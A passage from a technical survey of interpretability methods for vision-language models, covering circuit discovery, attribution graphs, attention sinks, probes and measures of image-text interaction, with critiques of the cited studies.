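| Ordering | A description of four coloured objects in a row, or a rendered scene | 87 / 74 | 77 / 81 | 76 / 46 |
| Factual recall | The name of a person or landmark, or a photograph | 74 / 68 | 83 / 45 | 81 / 67 |
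| Sentiment | A caption, or a picture of the scene | 97 / 93 | 98 / 70 | 99 / 93 |

The models usually did better with text than with images, but Pixtral did better with images in counting and ordering. Pixtral also got about three quarters of the arithmetic problems wrong in both text and images, so its arithmetic circuits are for a task it can barely do.

Every prompt has three parts. The data positions hold the picture or its text equivalent, the query positions hold the question, and the generation position is the last token, where the model produces its answer. Patching needs activations that correspond between prompts, so Nikankin and colleagues kept only prompts that fit a fixed template. For example, they cut every text caption to 20 tokens.

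They counted each attention head and each MLP neuron, at each position, as a separate component. Patching every component in turn would take too long, so they used attribution patching, which estimates all the effects from gradients. For component $u$, the estimate on one pair of prompts is

$$E(u) = \left| (a'_u - a_u)\, \frac{1}{5} \sum_{i=1}^{5} \frac{\partial\, \text{LD}_i}{\partial a_u} \right|$$

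Here $a_u$ is the component's activation on the original prompt, and $a'_u$ is its activation on a counterfactual prompt, chosen at random from prompts for the same task with a different answer. $\text{LD}_i$ is the logit difference between the two answers when the input embeddings lie $i/5$ of the way from the counterfactual to the original. The formula multiplies the change in activation by the output's average sensitivity to that activation. Averaging over five inputs makes the estimate less dependent on the slope at any single point.

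The researchers then kept a percentage of the highest-scoring components and gave all the others their counterfactual activations. They measured how much of the original logit difference survived:

$$F = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{circuit}} - \text{LD}_{\text{ablated}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{full}} - \text{LD}_{\text{ablated}}}$$

The terms in the denominator are the logit differences with nothing replaced and with everything replaced. This measure is called faithfulness, and the circuit for a task was the smallest set of components that scored above 80% on prompts not used to find it. In the invented bird example, where the logit difference ranges from −3 to 5, a circuit would need a difference above 3.4. Each circuit in the study contained at most 20% of the model's components, and the one for text arithmetic in Qwen2-VL contained only 1%. Circuits for images were generally larger, partly because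 images occupy more positions.

### Comparing circuits without matching patches to words

To compare the two circuits for a task, Nikankin and colleagues divided the number of shared components by the number in either circuit. Since large circuits share some components by chance, they corrected this ratio, the intersection over union (IoU), with random circuits of the same sizes:

$$\frac{\text{IoU} - \text{IoU}_{\text{random}}}{1 - \text{IoU}_{\text{random}}}$$

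A raw overlap of 0.28 with a random overlap of 0.10 would give a score of 0.20. They calculated the scores for heads and neurons separately and averaged the two, because there are far more neurons than heads.

The question has the same words in both forms, so its positions are easy to match. The data positions are harder to match because "banana" can be one token in a list, while a pictured banana covers several patches, and no single patch corresponds to the word. For the data positions, the researchers therefore ignored position and checked only whether the same head or neuron appeared in both circuits.

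Even by this looser standard, the data parts had almost no components in common. The overlap was 12% at the query positions, 38% at the generation position, and 18% on average overall.

Different components can still do the same job, so the researchers also swapped parts of the circuits. They ran a text task with the text circuit's data and generation components but the image circuit's query components, then did the reverse for the image task. The swap changed only which components kept their normal activations, and no activations moved between runs. Faithfulness stayed high when they swapped the query or generation components, but fell to the level of randomly chosen components when they swapped the data components.

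The models therefore seem to process words and patches differently at first, then use largely interchangeable components to read the question and produce the answer. The low overlap at the query positions may overstate the structural difference, because a model with redundant components can have several sufficient circuits. A good control would be to find two circuits for the same text task using separate sets of prompts. If those also overlapped by only 12%, the low overlap would be due more to the search method than to the modality.

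Yu and Ananiadou had found much more sharing in LLaVA, but they compared only its ten most important heads, while the 18% figure also covers thousands of neurons. The shared heads in NOTICE are evidence on a different question, because both of its corruptions start from a prompt with an image.

### Moving late representations to early layers

The swaps suggested that the accuracy gap comes from the data positions. Nikankin and colleagues compared each visual token with the tokens of the equivalent text at the same layer and found that similarity rose with depth. They suspected it rose too late, after the later positions had already taken in most of the image information.

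To test this, they used back-patching, a technique others had already applied to text models. They ran an image prompt and stored the visual tokens' activations from a late layer, then ran the prompt again and inserted those activations at an earlier layer. For counting in Gemma 3, moving activations from around layer 36 to around layer 5 worked best. With the best layers for each model and task, accuracy on images rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points, closing about 32% of the gap to text. The gains varied widely, with Pixtral improving by 17.8 points on sentiment and Qwen2-VL by only 0.3 on factual recall. On 3,000 questions from VQAv2, a standard test about photographs, the three models gained 3.2 to 4.6 points.

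Choosing the best layers inflates such figures, and back-patching also gives the visual tokens extra processing, which could itself raise accuracy. As a control, the researchers back-patched the text prompts and found smaller gains than for the visual tokens in about 79% of settings. But in some tasks, text accuracy was already too high to improve much. Qwen2-VL answered 99.2% of the typed calculations correctly without back-patching, so it could gain at most 0.8 points. Repeating the back-patching lowered accuracy in almost every case, so more processing does not help indefinitely.

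LatentLens also complicates the explanation, because it found that visual tokens resemble later-layer text almost from the start, which a same-layer comparison would miss. The experiment shows that late visual activations are useful in early layers, but their similarity to text may not be the reason.

### Attribution graphs for single images

The circuits above are lists of heads and neurons, with no indication of what each contributes. Yang and colleagues looked for more readable parts in Gemma 3 4B with transcoders and attribution graphs. The weight of an edge in such a graph depends on how much a feature writes in the direction that another feature reads:

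$$w_{s \to t} = d_s^{\top} J_{s \to t}\, e_t$$

where $d_s$ is the direction the source feature writes, $e_t$ the direction the target feature reads, and $J_{s \to t}$ the effect of the layers in between, with the attention pattern fixed.

In a text model's graph, no edge points backwards in the sequence. Gemma 3's image tokens attend to each other in both directions, so Yang and colleagues allowed edges both ways between them. The graph still has no loops because every edge leads to a later step in the network. This adaptation is small and leaves the formula unchanged.

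Naming the features took more work. Readers can often tell what a text feature represents from the words that activate it, but they can't tell from a label like "visual token 140" what the image shows there. The researchers used attention rollout, which multiplies the vision encoder's attention matrices across several layers, to estimate which parts of the image contributed to each visual token. They then looked for patterns in the highlighted regions, grouped similar features by hand and added up the connections between groups.

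The analysis required a lot of computation. Training the transcoders took about 60 hours on eight H100 graphics processors. Each attribution graph took 20 minutes on one H100, and collecting example inputs for its roughly 1,000 features took 20 hours of H100 time. A simple image of 256 tokens may supply no more than one useful example, while a text passage of a few hundred tokens can supply hundreds.

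### Mars and the sixth finger

Features that combined a thing's appearance with its meaning emerged around layer 20 of 34. Most earlier features belonged to one modality, but the researchers found a low-level feature for the numerals 0 to 5 that may combine the two.

In one test, Yang and colleagues gave the model a picture of Mars and the words "This is the planet". They suppressed the middle-layer visual features for Mars and activated features for Earth that they had found in a separate graph. Later features and the output changed to Earth. The picture of Mars also activated features for rockets and space shuttles, though neither was in the image.

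They made these edits in a version of Gemma whose MLPs were replaced with transcoders, and judged the results by inspection. The test therefore shows that the features control the replacement model, but not that the original Gemma would respond the same way.

Another image showed a hand with six fingers, and the model completed "The number of fingers in the image is" with "5". The paper gives two accounts of this mistake. According to the main text, features for "6" are present but weak, and stronger hand features activate "five". According to the appendix, the researchers found no feature for six, only a direct path from the image through a visual hand feature to the number 5, and the logit for "6" was no higher than for unrelated digits such as 7 or 1.

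The first account describes competition inside the language model, while in the second, the information may never have reached the model. A probe trained to count fingers from the visual tokens could help distinguish the two accounts. If the probe succeeded on hands with six fingers, the encoder must have passed on the information.

Yang and colleagues list several further limits. The attention maps sometimes fail to mark a relevant region. In arithmetic, features that help compute the answer are hard to distinguish from those that only represent it. Many almost identical visual features are active at once, perhaps because a separate transcoder for each layer cannot represent a feature that spans several layers. The manual grouping makes quantitative evaluation difficult. The study also covers only one model, whose encoder and two-way attention may have made the graphs unusually complicated.

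In a follow-up on the same model, *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026) compared transcoders with SAEs trained on the same MLP outputs. They used each to find the image patches that mattered most for a word in a caption, then removed those patches. In their examples, removing the patches found with the transcoders lowered the word's probability more than removing those found with the SAEs.

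They also paired photographs with questions that need no image, such as "What is 20 + 30?" Removing the ten patches that the transcoders ranked highest made almost no difference. This is weak evidence for the transcoders, because if the model ignores the photograph, removing any ten patches should have little effect. The graphs are more informative, since they showed hardly any connection between the image and the answer.

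Damianos and colleagues tried to predict false answers from the shape of the graph alone, using properties such as the distance between connected tokens. Their classifier reached an AUC of 0.68 on 150 answers, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The features were often broad. Only 4 of 40,960 were active for a single token, though this standard is strict, since even a clean "dog" feature would fail it by responding to "puppy".

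### The choice that frozen attention hides

Because attribution graphs fix the attention weights, they can credit an image token with an effect that depends on the question.

Suppose the question asks about a bird, and an attention head gives the wing token a weight of 0.8. If the wing's content would add 5 to the "goldfinch" logit at a weight of 1, it adds 4 here. If the question asked about the branch instead, the weight might be 0.1 and the wing would add 0.5. The word "bird" is therefore responsible for 3.5 of the 4 added to the logit, but the graph attributes all 4 to the wing because the word affected the logit only through the attention weight.

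Selecting part of the picture this way is one form of interaction between the modalities. To recover some of the missing explanation, a researcher can patch in the head's query vector from a run with a different question and check whether the attention weight and the answer change.

Frozen attention also leaves another explanation of the six-finger case untested. A visual token might have represented the sixth finger without the model ever attending to it. The graph would then show no path from that token, but it would not show why.

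### Transcoder error on text and mixed data

Yang and colleagues report that transcoders trained on text and images have lower error at every layer than transcoders trained on text alone. They suggest that visual features make the representations easier to explain. Their measure is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\text{mean squared error}}{\text{variance of the MLP's outputs}}$$

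They calculated the FVU for each transcoder on its own kind of data, as they acknowledge, so the two values have different denominators. For example, an error of 2 and a variance of 10 on text would give an FVU of 0.20, while an error of 3 and a variance of 30 on mixed data would give 0.10, although the error is larger. Image tokens may also be easier to reconstruct because many of them show similar background. The average could then fall even if the transcoder became worse at text.

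The comparison is therefore weak evidence that training on images improves a transcoder, and it cannot show how badly a transcoder trained only on text would do on images. To find out, researchers would have to run both transcoders on the same unseen text and images, and report each one's error on text and on images separately. Earlier work with text SAEs on visual tokens suggests that the text-only transcoder would do poorly on images, but that work did not test transcoders.

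### How much of the open problem remains

Lin and colleagues (2025) left open the problem of extracting the connected part of a multimodal model that performs a task, rather than single components that affect an answer. In *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI*, Agarwal (2025) went further and claimed that multimodal models have no equivalent of circuits. On this view, influence between modalities travels along distributed paths that researchers cannot isolate and patch, and different encoders have no common units.

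The circuits that Nikankin and colleagues found contradict the general form of that claim. In three VLMs, circuits made up of at most a fifth of the components preserved more than 80% of the effect on unseen prompts, and parts of the circuits could be swapped between modalities. For short questions with one-word answers, tools built for text have largely solved the problem described in the survey. The adaptations were paired tasks, image counterfactuals and a coarser comparison of positions, all of which belong to the second degree of change.

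The attribution graphs also needed little beyond mixed training data and edges in both directions. They give a more detailed account of single images, but they are a weaker answer to the survey because the hand-drawn circuits have no faithfulness score. Neither method has been shown to work on long answers or complicated visual reasoning.

Agarwal's point about different encoders still partly holds, because these circuits begin where visual tokens enter the language model. They leave out the vision encoder, which determines what those tokens contain and may have lost the missing finger in the six-finger case.

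## Attention to the image, use of the image, and the influence of text

Because attribution graphs hold attention weights fixed, they cannot explain how a model selects part of a picture. Many researchers instead draw the weights over the photograph as a heat map. If the goldfinch's wing lights up, some position gave the wing's token a large attention weight, but this doesn't establish that the model recognised the wing or based its answer on it. A researcher needs a probe or a lens to find out whether the activations contain information about the wing, and an intervention, such as masking the token or patching, to find out whether the answer depends on that information.

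Even within one attention head, a large weight can have a small effect. Position $j$ adds the vector $\alpha_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$ to position $i$, where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight and $W_{OV}$ determines what the head passes on. Suppose a background token has a weight of 0.6 and its vector $x_j W_{OV}$ has length 0.1, while a wing token has a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 5. The background token is six times as bright on the attention map, but it adds a vector of length 0.06, while the wing token adds one of length 0.5.

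### Visual tokens that do not describe their own patch

A heat map also relies on the assumption that each visual token describes the patch under it, although the vision encoder has already mixed information between patches. In 2023, Darcet and colleagues described an extreme case in vision transformers, where a few tokens, mostly in uninformative background, had abnormally large norms (vector lengths) and seemed to hold information about the whole image. Adding "register" tokens gave the network another place to store this information and made its feature maps more useful for finding objects.

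*To Sink or Not to Sink* (Luo, Fan et al., 2025) studied such tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Most of the encoder's output vectors had a norm below 60, but three to five per image exceeded 100. While the model generated its answers, each high-norm token received 1.13% of the attention on average, compared with 0.15% for an ordinary visual token. The researchers then blocked attention to the visual tokens inside the language model, so that these tokens could not exchange information, and decoded each one into words. On 300 photographs of cats, the high-norm tokens produced cat-related words much more often than the others did, and the result was similar for 300 photographs of people.

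They also gave the model either the high-norm tokens alone or all the others. With the high-norm tokens alone, the model did well on questions about the general content of simple images, while removing them helped with questions about local detail.

Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, dispute that high-norm visual tokens describe the image. They averaged these tokens within each of 1,000 images and found that the averages from different images had cosine similarities above 0.99. Removing the tokens from LLaVA-1.5-7B barely changed its average benchmark score, from 52.7 to 52.8. They report that the language model largely ignores these tokens, which contradicts Luo and colleagues' measurement. The two groups used different norm thresholds, 75 and 100, so they may have selected partly different tokens.

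High similarity does not rule out content specific to an image. For example, the vectors $(100, 5)$ and $(100, -5)$ have a cosine of 0.995, but their second coordinates are opposite. A large component common to all images can obscure a smaller one that varies. The results on cats and people suggest that the smaller component exists, because identical tokens could not produce different words. The removal test shows that the model can do without the high-norm tokens when it has the other tokens, which may contain the same information.

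### Visual attention sinks

Language models give a lot of attention to a few tokens with little meaning, such as the marker that starts a text. Researchers call them attention sinks. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, found visual tokens that behave the same way. These tokens stayed bright on the heat map whichever word the model was processing, and they had extreme values in the same dimensions of the residual stream as the start marker. For LLaVA-1.5-7B these are dimensions 1415 and 2533, which gives the score

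$$\phi(x) = \max_{d \in \{1415,\, 2533\}} \frac{|x_d|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{k=1}^{D} x_k^2}}$$

where $D$ is the length of the vector $x$. Kang and colleagues counted a visual token as a sink if its score was at least 20, meaning that one of the two entries was at least 20 times the root mean square of all entries. Most sinks lay in the background. When the researchers stopped text tokens from attending to them, performance barely changed, while masking the same number of random visual tokens reduced it substantially. The sinks also added much shorter vectors to the text positions than other visual tokens did.

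Kang and colleagues then moved 60% of the attention on sinks, in text as well as in the image, to other visual tokens, but only in heads that already attended mostly to non-sink visual tokens. LLaVA-1.5-7B improved from 62.0% to 63.5% on GQA, and five other VLMs also improved on most tests. When the researchers made the same change in every head, the model could no longer produce answers. Sinks may therefore matter to a head even if they contribute no content. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to add can keep its contribution small by attending to a token that passes on almost nothing.

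*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports that when a visual sink disappears in models with full attention, its attention goes to the text sink rather than back to the relevant object. Fan and colleagues saw the same after removing sinks from LLaVA. The answers hardly change, but the attention heat map does, which affects methods that use the map to crop an image or discard tokens.

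A sink can also influence how a head divides its attention among other tokens. *Beyond the Sink Token* (2026) examines a sink in the part of the prompt template that precedes the image. The keys of image and question tokens have components along the direction of that sink's key. Shrinking these components changes how much attention the image receives relative to the question, so masking the sink tests only part of its role.

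Visual sinks and high-norm encoder tokens look alike on an attention heat map. Luo and colleagues found that sinks formed inside the language model each received 1.27% of the attention, close to the 1.13% for high-norm tokens. But the high-norm tokens had their extreme values in dimensions 982, 2494 and 3263, and decoding these tokens into words gave evidence that they carry content. Researchers can tell the two groups apart by checking these dimensions, which attention weights do not show.

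### Attention to the evidence behind a wrong answer

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, asked whether VLMs give wrong answers because they miss the relevant part of an image. To compare image and text, they defined relative attention per token (RAPT). For a section $S$ of the input,

$$\text{RAPT}_S = \frac{A_S / |S|}{A / n}$$

where $A_S$ is the attention on that section, $|S|$ its number of tokens, $A$ the attention on the whole input and $n$ the total number of tokens. Suppose an input has 576 visual tokens and 64 text tokens, and the image gets 54% of the attention. Its RAPT is 0.6, while that of the text is 4.6. A low RAPT is therefore compatible with the image getting most of the attention. If the text section includes a sink, that one token can also raise the section's RAPT considerably.

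In LLaVA-1.5-7B, text had a higher RAPT than the image in every layer, but the image's RAPT rose in deeper layers. Liu and colleagues then used questions for which people had drawn boxes around the evidence in the image. In several VLM families, deeper layers gave more attention to patches inside the boxes than to other patches even when the model answered incorrectly, which they call "seeing but not believing". The choice of layer matters, since *SAGE* (2026) found that early and final layers attend to nearly the same image regions whatever the prompt, while the regions that middle layers attend to change with the prompt.

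The phrase is stronger than the attention data can support. A model may attend to the right line of a receipt even though its encoder has blurred the digits. In their second experiment, Liu and colleagues darkened the parts of each image that received little attention, then asked the question again. Across eight VLMs and four tests of reading text in images, exact-match accuracy rose by an average of 5.67 percentage points. But the encoder also processes the darkened image again, with fewer distractions, so the gain could come from better encoding as well as better use of the encoded image. For the LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5 models, the researchers had to take the attention maps from Qwen2.5-VL. The largest gain, 11.1 points on LLaVA-NeXT-7B, is therefore weak evidence of what that model had found by itself. Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3, with their own maps, gained between 4.6 and 6.5 points.

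*Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) adds the missing test of whether the model encodes the relevant visual information. It uses altered pictures, such as animals with three legs, in which VLMs often miscount. Probes could read the altered detail from the vision encoder's output, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B attended to the right area while answering. These results make it unlikely that the model simply fails to encode the detail. Showing that the memorised answer overrides the visual information would still require an intervention on that answer.

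### What reinforcement learning changes

Repeating the same measurements during training can show which of them change as a model's answers improve. In *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B in four environments with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful actions. The model crosses a grid with holes in FrozenLake, pushes a box to a target in Sokoban, combines number cards to make 12 in EzPoints, and searches 3D rooms for objects in Navigation. FrozenLake success rose from 15.6% to 78.1%. The model also got better at answering plain questions about still images from the environments, by up to about 11 percentage points, whereas training on examples of expert play did not improve these answers.

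The researchers trained probes on the same questions at 11 points during training. The table gives accuracy in percent for two environments. Its last two rows are for the model before reinforcement learning.

| Measurement | FrozenLake: number of holes | Sokoban: number of boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the vision encoder, range during training | 65.6–68.9 | 20.7–23.6 |
| Probe on layer 17 of the language model, start and later | 80.6, then 93.3 | 47.9, then 63.6 |
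| The model's own answers | 28.9 | 25.0 |
| The model's own answers with extra attention to the image | 33.9 | 27.9 |

Before training, a probe could read the number of holes from layer 17 in 80.6% of cases, but the model answered correctly in only 28.9%. The information was available, but the gap overstates how much of it the model fails to use, because the probe learned from labelled examples of this same question. Even before training, the probe also did better on layer 17 than on the encoder, so some of the processing that makes the count readable happens inside the language model. If that processing counts as perception, the paper's title claims too much, because the encoder results only rule out a consistent improvement in what a probe can read from the encoder's output.

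During training, the image's RAPT rose from 0.340 to 0.358 while the text's fell from 2.698 to 2.660. If every token belongs to one of these two groups, the image's total share of attention rose only from about 24.5% to 25.8%. To test whether extra attention helps, Zhang and colleagues returned to the untrained model and added a constant $\lambda$ to the attention scores of all image tokens in the second half of its layers. The last row of the table shows the result. The same boost to text tokens lowered FrozenLake accuracy to 23.3%.

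The boost was probably larger than the change it was meant to imitate. If the image's share of attention is $s$, the constant changes it to

$$s' = \frac{s\,e^{\lambda}}{s\,e^{\lambda} + 1 - s}$$

The smallest nonzero constant the researchers tried was 0.25, which would raise a share of 24.5% to 29.4%. On Qwen3-VL, the attention boost raised FrozenLake accuracy from 42.2% to 53.3%, more than the 51.9% from reinforcement learning. The experiment shows that attention to the image affects the answers, but reinforcement learning may have improved them partly in another way. Zhang and colleagues tested the boost on questions about still images and do not claim that it supplies the planning skills the model learned.

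### When a prompt can alter visual tokens

If the image precedes the question, as in LLaVA, the causal mask prevents the question from affecting the activations at the visual tokens at any layer. The question can still change which visual tokens later positions attend to. The same is true with two-way attention among image tokens, as in Gemma 3, because the image tokens still cannot attend to the later text. *Let ViT Speak* (2026) uses a similar mask, with two-way attention over the image and a causal mask over the text that follows.

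Visual tokens can attend to text that precedes the image, so a system message or an earlier turn in the conversation can affect them even when the current question cannot. Researchers can check their software by asking two different questions after the same image and confirming that the visual activations match.

Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026), in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, put the text before the image in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. The images contained two or three coloured shapes, and a typical prompt asked what was above the green square. In Qwen2.5-VL, a linear probe on an object's visual tokens could predict whether the prompt referred to that object. Accuracy was near chance in the early layers and highest in the middle to late ones. With no text, or with a caption that only listed objects, accuracy stayed at chance.

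To test whether the model uses this marking, the researchers took an object's average activations when the prompt referred to it and subtracted its average activations when the prompt did not. Adding the resulting direction to the wrong object, or removing it from the right one, changed about 60% of correct counting answers and nearly all correct answers to yes/no and spatial questions. Random directions of the same length had less effect. The directions also worked on 100 COCO photographs and mostly transferred between tasks, although the direction from spatial questions transferred poorly to counting. The researchers used separate validation examples to choose the strength of the edit and the block of 15 layers where they applied it.

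Prompts also strengthened particular attributes. An instruction to focus on shape moved an object's visual tokens further along the direction for its shape, with little change along the direction for its colour. For spatial questions, this strengthening appeared several layers after the marking. When Song and colleagues froze the relevant object's tokens from a given layer onward, the logit gap between its colour and the other object's colour shrank. But freezing stops all processing of those tokens, including any unrelated to the prompt.

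Fan and colleagues had found that skipping the language model's attention among visual tokens and its MLPs at those positions hardly changes scores on most standard tests. This is compatible with Song and colleagues' results because a smaller logit gap often leaves the answer unchanged, and a model that receives the image first does no such recoding, so skipping these steps cannot remove it. Song and colleagues' evidence comes mostly from simple synthetic pictures and covers only shape and colour.

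### Text bias learned in training

Language can also shape visual tokens through training, even if the image comes first in the prompt. Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Overwrites Vision*, argue that training pushes visual tokens too close to text, a problem they call over-alignment. They took token embeddings from training captions, computed their mean $m$ and found the principal components $k_1, k_2, \ldots$, the directions along which the embeddings vary most. The first few were nearly the same across several text collections. The researchers then removed these directions from each visual token $v$:

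$$v' = v - \sum_{i=1}^{K} \big((v - m) \cdot k_i\big)\, k_i$$

They tested the edit on LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B without further training. The share of captions that mentioned an object missing from the picture fell from 52.8% to 45.6% for LLaVA and from 35.2% to 29.8% for Qwen. The share of present objects that LLaVA mentioned also fell, from 77.9% to 75.1%, so some of its improvement may come from mentioning fewer objects overall. Qwen's share rose slightly, from 67.1% to 67.5%. In pictures of dining tables without the usual people, cups or bottles, the edit reduced false mentions of them by more than half on average.

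These results are good evidence that the removed directions contribute to false descriptions. The claim that language overwrites visual detail depends more on probes for 80 kinds of object, which became more accurate after the edit. But removing directions cannot create information, and any linear classifier that works on $v'$ can be rewritten, apart from a constant, as one that works equally well on $v$. Directly after the edit, higher accuracy can only mean that the details became easier for the probe to learn, perhaps because large, irrelevant variation was gone. Later layers could differ more because they process the edited tokens further.

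The logit lens results have a similar weakness. After the edit, labels such as "a" and "in" were replaced by labels such as "doorway" and "man". But if the removed directions favour common function words, the labels would change even if nothing else about the token did. Removing equally large directions unrelated to text would be a useful control for both tests. Saini and colleagues acknowledge that a few linear directions may not capture the bias, especially for unfamiliar kinds of image.

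### Counterparts outside multimodal models

The table compares each phenomenon with its closest relative in models of a single modality.

| Phenomenon in VLMs | Closest relative | Tools that detect it together |
|---|---|---|
| Visual tokens that describe more than their patch | High-norm tokens in image-only transformers; text tokens that absorb context | Norms, decoding into words, removal |
| Visual attention sinks | Start markers and punctuation in language models | Attention weights, sink dimensions, masking |
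| Evidence that a model attends to but does not use | Language models that ignore facts in retrieved documents | Attention weights, probes, interventions |
| A prompt that recodes the image | Earlier text that changes how a model represents later text | Probes, steering, freezing |
| Text bias in visual tokens | No close relative | Principal components, probes, removal |

Only the last phenomenon requires two modalities by definition. When a prompt recodes an image, text affects the image, but the causal mask permits this for the same reason it lets one sentence affect the next. Liu and colleagues compare their finding to the case of retrieved documents, and some robot models likewise encode an instruction but don't use it. A researcher could also compute RAPT for a retrieved document and a question, with no image involved.

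All of these tools already existed for single-modality models, and the changes were mostly new comparison inputs or reference directions, which is the second degree on the scale. Multimodal models add more ways to misread the results of one tool used alone. Zhang and colleagues combined attention, probes and an intervention, but they compared averages over many questions. A stricter test of "seeing but not believing" would examine individual wrong answers. For each one, it would use a probe to confirm that the evidence is readable at the tokens the model attends to, then patch the later positions from a matched run with the correct answer to find where the information stops having an effect.

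## Measuring the interaction between image and text

Most of the tests described so far change the photograph, the question or one set of activations, keep everything else the same, and measure how much the change matters. Finding out whether the effect of the photograph depends on the question takes more runs.

### Four runs instead of two

Suppose a VLM answers "yes" or "no" to the questions $T_1$ ("Is this a goldfinch?") and $T_2$ ("Is this a bullfinch?") about a photograph of a goldfinch, $I_1$, and one of a bullfinch, $I_2$. Let $s$ be the logit of "yes". The interaction contrast is

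$$\Delta = s(I_1,T_1) - s(I_1,T_2) - s(I_2,T_1) + s(I_2,T_2)$$

If the image and the question each add a fixed amount, so that $s(I,T) = f(I) + g(T)$, the contrast adds each amount once and subtracts it once, so it is zero. The table shows two invented models in which the logit of "no" is always 2.5.

| Input | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Goldfinch photo, goldfinch question | 4 | 4 |
| Goldfinch photo, bullfinch question | 1 | 1 |
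| Bullfinch photo, goldfinch question | 1 | 1 |
| Bullfinch photo, bullfinch question | 4 | −2 |
| Contrast | 6 | 0 |

In model A, changing either input alone lowers the score by 3, but changing both leaves it unchanged because the new question matches the new photograph. Model B adds the two effects, so changing both lowers the score by 6. Model A answers all four questions correctly, but model B incorrectly outputs "no" for the bullfinch.

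Patching one modality at a time can reproduce only the first three rows, where the two models agree, so it can't distinguish them. Repeating the image patch under the second question solves this problem. In model A, replacing the goldfinch with the bullfinch lowers the score by 3 under $T_1$ and raises it by 3 under $T_2$. The difference between these effects is the contrast of 6.

Changing one input at a time can also miss overlapping information. If the prompt names the bird that the photograph shows, either source may be enough for the answer. Changing either input alone then leaves the score at 4, while changing both lowers it to 0, so the contrast is −4. A positive contrast means that the two inputs have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects, and a negative one usually means that they overlap.

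The result also depends on the scale. Model B has no interaction in its logits, but its probabilities of "yes" are 0.82, 0.18, 0.18 and 0.01, which give a contrast of 0.46. Researchers therefore have to choose a scale before they can report that two inputs interact.

### Measures from before 2025

In Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, the test was to remove all interaction from a trained model's outputs and check whether its accuracy fell. Their method, EMAP, runs the model on every combination of the $N$ texts and $N$ images in a test set, including mismatched ones. For text $t_i$ and image $v_i$ it then replaces the model's output with

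$$\hat{f}(t_i, v_i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j f(t_i, v_j) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_j f(t_j, v_i) - \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{j,k} f(t_j, v_k)$$

The three terms are the average for this text over all images, the average for this image over all texts, and the overall average. Hessel and Lee prove that no other sum of a text score and an image score comes closer to the model's outputs in squared error. For model A, every average is 2.5, so EMAP returns 2.5 in all four cases. The logit of "no" is also 2.5, so the answers are tied after the projection.

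They first tried the method on artificial data that requires interaction. A small neural network's accuracy fell from 99.0% to 53.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. They then tested LXMERT, a transformer that chose among about 3,100 possible answers on VQA2 and 1,800 on GQA. Its accuracy fell from 70.3% to 40.5% on VQA2 and from 60.3% to 41.0% on GQA. These lower scores were still above the 23.4% and 18.1% from always giving the most common answer, so LXMERT also gained some accuracy from each input separately.

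On seven tasks that used social media posts, such as classifying the sentiment of a tweet or the intent of an Instagram post, removing the interaction often reduced accuracy only slightly or not at all. This was true even where the flexible model had beaten a linear one. A better score from a model that can combine image and text is therefore weak evidence that it does so. Those models are old, and their scores don't apply to current VLMs, but the warning about comparing models still does.

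EMAP produces one result for a whole test set, and it needs $N^2$ model runs for $N$ examples, or 250,000 for 500. It also misses any interaction that changes the outputs without changing accuracy. DIME (Lyu et al., 2022) works on one example at a time. It treats the EMAP output, $\hat{f}$, as the separate contributions of image and text and the remainder, $f - \hat{f}$, as their interaction, then estimates which words and image regions each part depends on.

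MultiViz, which Liang and colleagues published in 2023, looks for interacting pairs with second derivatives. For small changes $\delta x$ in an image feature and $\delta y$ in a word's embedding,

$$\Delta \approx \frac{\partial^2 s}{\partial x\, \partial y}\, \delta x\, \delta y$$

The derivative is zero for any additive model. It can also be zero for a model in which image and text do interact, because a network with only ReLU units is piecewise linear, and a small change in the input rarely crosses from one linear piece to another. MultiViz combines these scores with displays of single-modality importance, internal features and their link to the prediction. In user studies, the displays helped people predict a model's answers and find its errors, but the studies did not test the interaction scores by themselves.

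MM-SHAP, by Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), instead measures how much a model relies on each modality. It gives every word and image region a Shapley value, the average change in the output when that input joins a random selection of the others, and reports the text's share of the total absolute value. Across six models and four tasks, Parcalabescu and Frank found that a model could rely much more heavily on either the text or the image, although researchers had often assumed that models relied more on text.

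An equal split between image and text doesn't show that they interact. Suppose one model scores 6 with both inputs and 0 otherwise, while another adds 3 for the image and 3 for the text. The image and the text each get a Shapley value of 3 in both models, because the method divides any joint effect equally. In model A, both Shapley values are 0 if the second photograph and question serve as the baseline, even though the contrast is 6.

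### Pairs of patches and words

Newer methods assign interaction scores to particular pairs. *MultiSHAP* (2025) uses the Shapley interaction index, which takes a patch $p$ and a word $t$ and computes their contrast against many backgrounds:

$$\Phi_{pt} = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{2\,(n-1)!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{p,t\}) - v(S \cup \{p\}) - v(S \cup \{t\}) + v(S)\big]$$

Here $n$ is the total number of patches and words, $S$ runs over all selections that contain neither $p$ nor $t$, and $v$ is the model's score when it receives only the selected inputs. The bracketed expression is the interaction contrast, with "present" and "absent" replacing the two photographs and two questions. Positive interaction scores indicate pairs that work together, and negative ones indicate pairs that overlap or conflict.

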